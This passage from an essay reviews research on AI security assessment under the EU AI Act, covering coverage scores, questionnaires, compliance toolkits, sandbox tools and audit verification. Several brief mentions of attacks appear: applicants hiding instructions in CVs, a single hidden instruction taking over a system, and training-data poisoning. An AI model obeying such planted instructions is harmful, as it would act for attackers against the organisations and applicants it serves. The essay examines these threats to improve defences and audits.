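Legal requirements can still lead to assessments that would not otherwise happen. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of providers' duties, with lower limits for small companies. A security manager who asks for two weeks of testing can weigh the cost against a possible fine. Urgent tasks kept some participants in the New York trial from using threat modelling, and a legal deadline makes the assessment urgent too. Shared terms such as "residual risk" also mean that developers and lawyers do not have to invent a vocabulary for each project.

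The same pressures can favour paperwork. Suppose the retailer uses 40 AI tools and has 40 working days before an audit. An assessor could spend one day on each tool, filling in a template, or five days on each of the eight tools that handle payments or personal data, testing them properly. If the auditor counts completed assessments, the first plan scores 100% and the second 20%, although the second may well prevent more harm. In their agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which organisations optimise for the metric and their defences hardly improve.

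Legal deadlines can also come later than the risks they are meant to address. A provider that had planned to assess its CV software by August 2026 can now wait until December 2027 without breaking the Act's high-risk rules, but applicants can hide instructions in their CVs in the meantime.

### What a coverage score measures

Some researchers have tried to turn requirements like these into a score. *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* (Ekeh, 2026) presents a method, from ongoing doctoral research, for assessing how far a system meets a defined set of functional and security requirements. It focuses on security because, in Ekeh's view, frameworks covering every aspect of trustworthy AI, from fairness to transparency, are overwhelmingly complex for companies to apply.

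The assessor first uses a system's public documentation to fill in a general model of an AI system, with parts such as the training data, the trained model and the interface that receives users' inputs. The assessor then checks which requirements the documented system fulfils, and next analyses its security to identify threats and possible controls. Finally, the assessor scores the system again as if those controls were in place.

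Ekeh applied the method to eight systems based on language models, including Mistral AI, Llama 3.3, Pythia and Qwen3. All eight fulfilled less than 40% of the security requirements as documented, and more than 60% with the controls applied in the analysis. Functional coverage varied more, from 38.2% for OpenELM to over 60% for three of the systems, and no system changed its functional band in the second round.

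"Coverage" here means the share of requirements fulfilled, not the share of relevant threats that an assessment finds. Suppose there are 20 security requirements of equal weight, and a developer's documentation shows that the system meets seven of them. The score is 35%. The assessor then proposes controls that would meet eight more, and the score rises to 75% even though nobody has installed them. The five requirements left out of the score may also include the most important one. If one of them concerns untrusted input, an attacker could still take over the system with a single hidden instruction.

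The first score depends heavily on what the developer chose to publish. A company might limit queries to its model without saying so, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, and an assessor with only public documents would have no evidence of the limit. Another company could raise its score by adding a page of documentation without changing its software. Several of the eight systems are models that anyone can download and run. The organisation that runs such a model decides whether to restrict access or log its use, so the model's documentation could hardly show whether these controls are in place.

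The rise in the second round is even weaker evidence of security, because an assessor who looks for unmet requirements and then assumes controls that meet them will nearly always get a higher score. To find out whether the controls work, someone would have to attack the system before and after installing them, as with the improvements assumed for the five open-source projects.

Ekeh also reports results in wide bands, so a rise from 39% to 62% would look the same as a rise from 5% to 95%. The uniform result is therefore less striking, since the eight systems may have differed a good deal within each band.

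A buyer could still use the score, which measures documentation, to prepare questions. If a supplier's documentation omits 13 of 20 requirements, the buyer can ask about those 13 and request test reports for the most important ones. Ekeh plans to automate the assessment, compare its results with those of human experts, and align the framework with the AI Act. The comparison could show whether the automated scores are reliable, but if the experts read the same documents, it would not show whether those documents describe the real system.

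### Questionnaires and unchecked tools

Reliance on what people say about their own systems is an old problem. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 frameworks collected in November 2022 from governments, companies and other organisations. Most cover responsible AI broadly, with security as one topic among several.

Thirteen of the 16 frameworks set out a procedure, and all 13 rely on questionnaires or checklists answered by people involved with the system, such as its developers. Xia and colleagues warn that these subjective answers can bias the result, and call for objective tools and techniques. The other three, including a 2022 draft of NIST's framework, offer more general guidance.

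The frameworks often gave little guidance on what to do after finding a risk. Five specified measures for reducing risks, seven mentioned such measures without much detail, and four did not cover them. Two briefly considered the risks that remain after mitigation or that mitigation creates. One of these only included the question "Are there any residual risks?", which an assessor could answer "no" without further work.

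Xia and colleagues also point out that a question can be concrete for one reader and vague for another. "Have you protected the training data against tampering?" gives a manager a definite question to ask. The engineer who has to answer it still needs to know which data and attackers it covers, and what evidence would justify a "yes". A questionnaire that links each question to a particular test would serve both, but it takes more work to write, and somebody has to update the tests.

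The collection is now four years old, and many of these frameworks may have changed. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews a different and much larger sample of 226 tools that give concrete guidance on responsible AI, drawn from the research literature and earlier reviews. Most help designers and developers with data and statistical modelling. Far fewer are for organisations' leaders or the people a system affects, and few help anyone decide whether to use AI at all.

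Only 36.3% of the tools, or about 82, came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, and a hypothetical case study was enough to count. Some of the other 144 tools may work well, and people may have tested them after publication. But a company that picks a tool from this literature will usually have to find out for itself whether its staff can use it. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that unvalidated tools can give a false sense of assurance.

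### A toolkit for the AI Act

*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool that did undergo user trials. Academics in Britain and an AI company in Italy built the tool, a free web application that guides providers of high-risk systems through the AI Act. It covers seven areas, including data governance and risk assessment. Each task explains what to do, why it matters and how it relates to the Act, and most tasks include a form to fill in. Users can export their answers as a PDF for an auditor.

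The joint team did not want to present responsible AI as something users could complete, so it at first planned no way to mark a task as done. But development projects have end points and limited staff, and a toolkit that felt impossible to finish could be daunting. The team settled on colours that indicate progress without ticks or percentages. Rigour and usability are in tension here because a progress bar makes a tool easier to use, but a full bar can suggest that the system is safe.

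In August and September 2024, the researchers held sessions with three groups: three executives of a small AI company, 17 employees of a multinational telecommunications company, and 54 practitioners on a master's programme. The telecommunications group included developers, data protection officers and lawyers. Participants found the toolkit easy to navigate and compared it to product management software. They also wanted it to work inside the project management programs they already used. Similarly, the small company's developers in the 2026 case study wanted threats to appear in their ticket system.

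Several participants asked whether completing every task would make them fully compliant. The researchers added an introductory section to correct that expectation, but did not report whether later users understood it. The question suggests that even people who work with AI professionally can mistake a finished form for proof of compliance, and a small company without a lawyer might be more likely to.

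The sessions tested only how people reacted to the toolkit. Nobody checked whether the participants could produce a correct risk assessment with it. Hollanek and colleagues give no usability scores, and they list tests on real projects as future work.

### One tool for engineers and regulators

Regulators face a related difficulty because they have to interpret technical evidence about systems they did not build. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments where providers can develop and test systems with guidance from the authorities. Under the European Parliament's timeline, each country should have one running by 2 August 2027.

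*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed for these sandboxes. Users can choose tests from a catalogue, run them, discuss the results on a shared dashboard and generate a report. A tamper-proof log records each test, which should make the report easier to trace.

The researchers revised the design over three rounds. In the first, they presented the idea to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical users really understood it. In the second, they showed a working prototype to 40 people at a festival and 60 at a workshop that included regulators. The participants still found it too focused on technical assessment. Some organisations would need only lighter checks, and some would not know how to classify their own system.

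For the third round, the researchers added a form that helps users describe their system, and put checklists of controls alongside the technical tests. Both technical and non-technical people responded well. The feedback came from observed demonstrations and conversations, mostly at conferences. The researchers did not measure whether regulators interpreted the results correctly, and they have not yet tried the tool in a live sandbox.

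Putting checklists and tests in one place makes the tool useful to more people, but it could blur the difference between them. A regulator might see "input filtering: yes" beside "hidden instructions blocked: 288 of 300" and give both the same weight, even though the first may be only the provider's claim. A dashboard could reduce this risk by labelling each item as a statement, a document or a test result.

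Even a genuine test result needs interpretation. Landa-Oregi and colleagues give the example of software that recognises objects with 99% accuracy, which may be good enough for a security camera that alerts a guard but would be unacceptable for a car that has to detect pedestrians. An engineer can measure the accuracy, but deciding whether it is appropriate also takes knowledge of the use and the law. Replacing the figure with a green tick would make the result easier to read but hide the judgement that the regulator most needs to examine.

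### Whether anyone can check

In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues conclude that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards. They mention NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the documents affected. Some members of the group have a commercial interest in audits, but the gap is plain in the documents themselves, which leave the choice of tests and thresholds largely to the organisation under assessment.

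The gap matters most to buyers, who often have little else to go on. Suppose that 30 of 100 suppliers have strong defences, and that an audit of documents alone passes 27 of them. It also passes 42 of the 70 weaker suppliers, because their paperwork is good. Only 39% of the suppliers that pass are then strong, compared with 30% of all suppliers, so the certificate adds little. If auditors also attacked the systems, and passed the same 27 strong suppliers but only seven weaker ones, 79% of those that passed would be strong.

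These figures are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones for AI security. Gekker and colleagues recommend research to find them by examining whether audits detect real vulnerabilities, whether different auditors agree, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents.

They also propose audit procedures that test what an organisation has actually put in place, with set rules for sampling, interviews and technical tests. Continuous checks could supplement periodic audits, which would help with AI systems that change between audits. They suggest keeping auditors independent by rotating them and separating audits from paid advice. American law already restricts the consulting that financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

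Such audits would cost more than reading a file. The US nuclear regulator, which Gekker and colleagues offer as a model for continuous oversight, keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. That much oversight would be excessive for a retailer's chatbot. Gekker and colleagues accept that audits should vary with the size of the organisation, provided high-risk systems still receive a rigorous one.

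Reliable tests do not yet exist for many attacks on AI, so more money would not solve every problem. An auditor can check who has access to a model's files, but may have no reliable way to confirm that nobody has poisoned its training data. Gekker and colleagues advise auditors to admit such limits instead of claiming to assess what they cannot measure. On the audit form, this would mean writing "not verified" even though a compliance officer would much prefer a tick.
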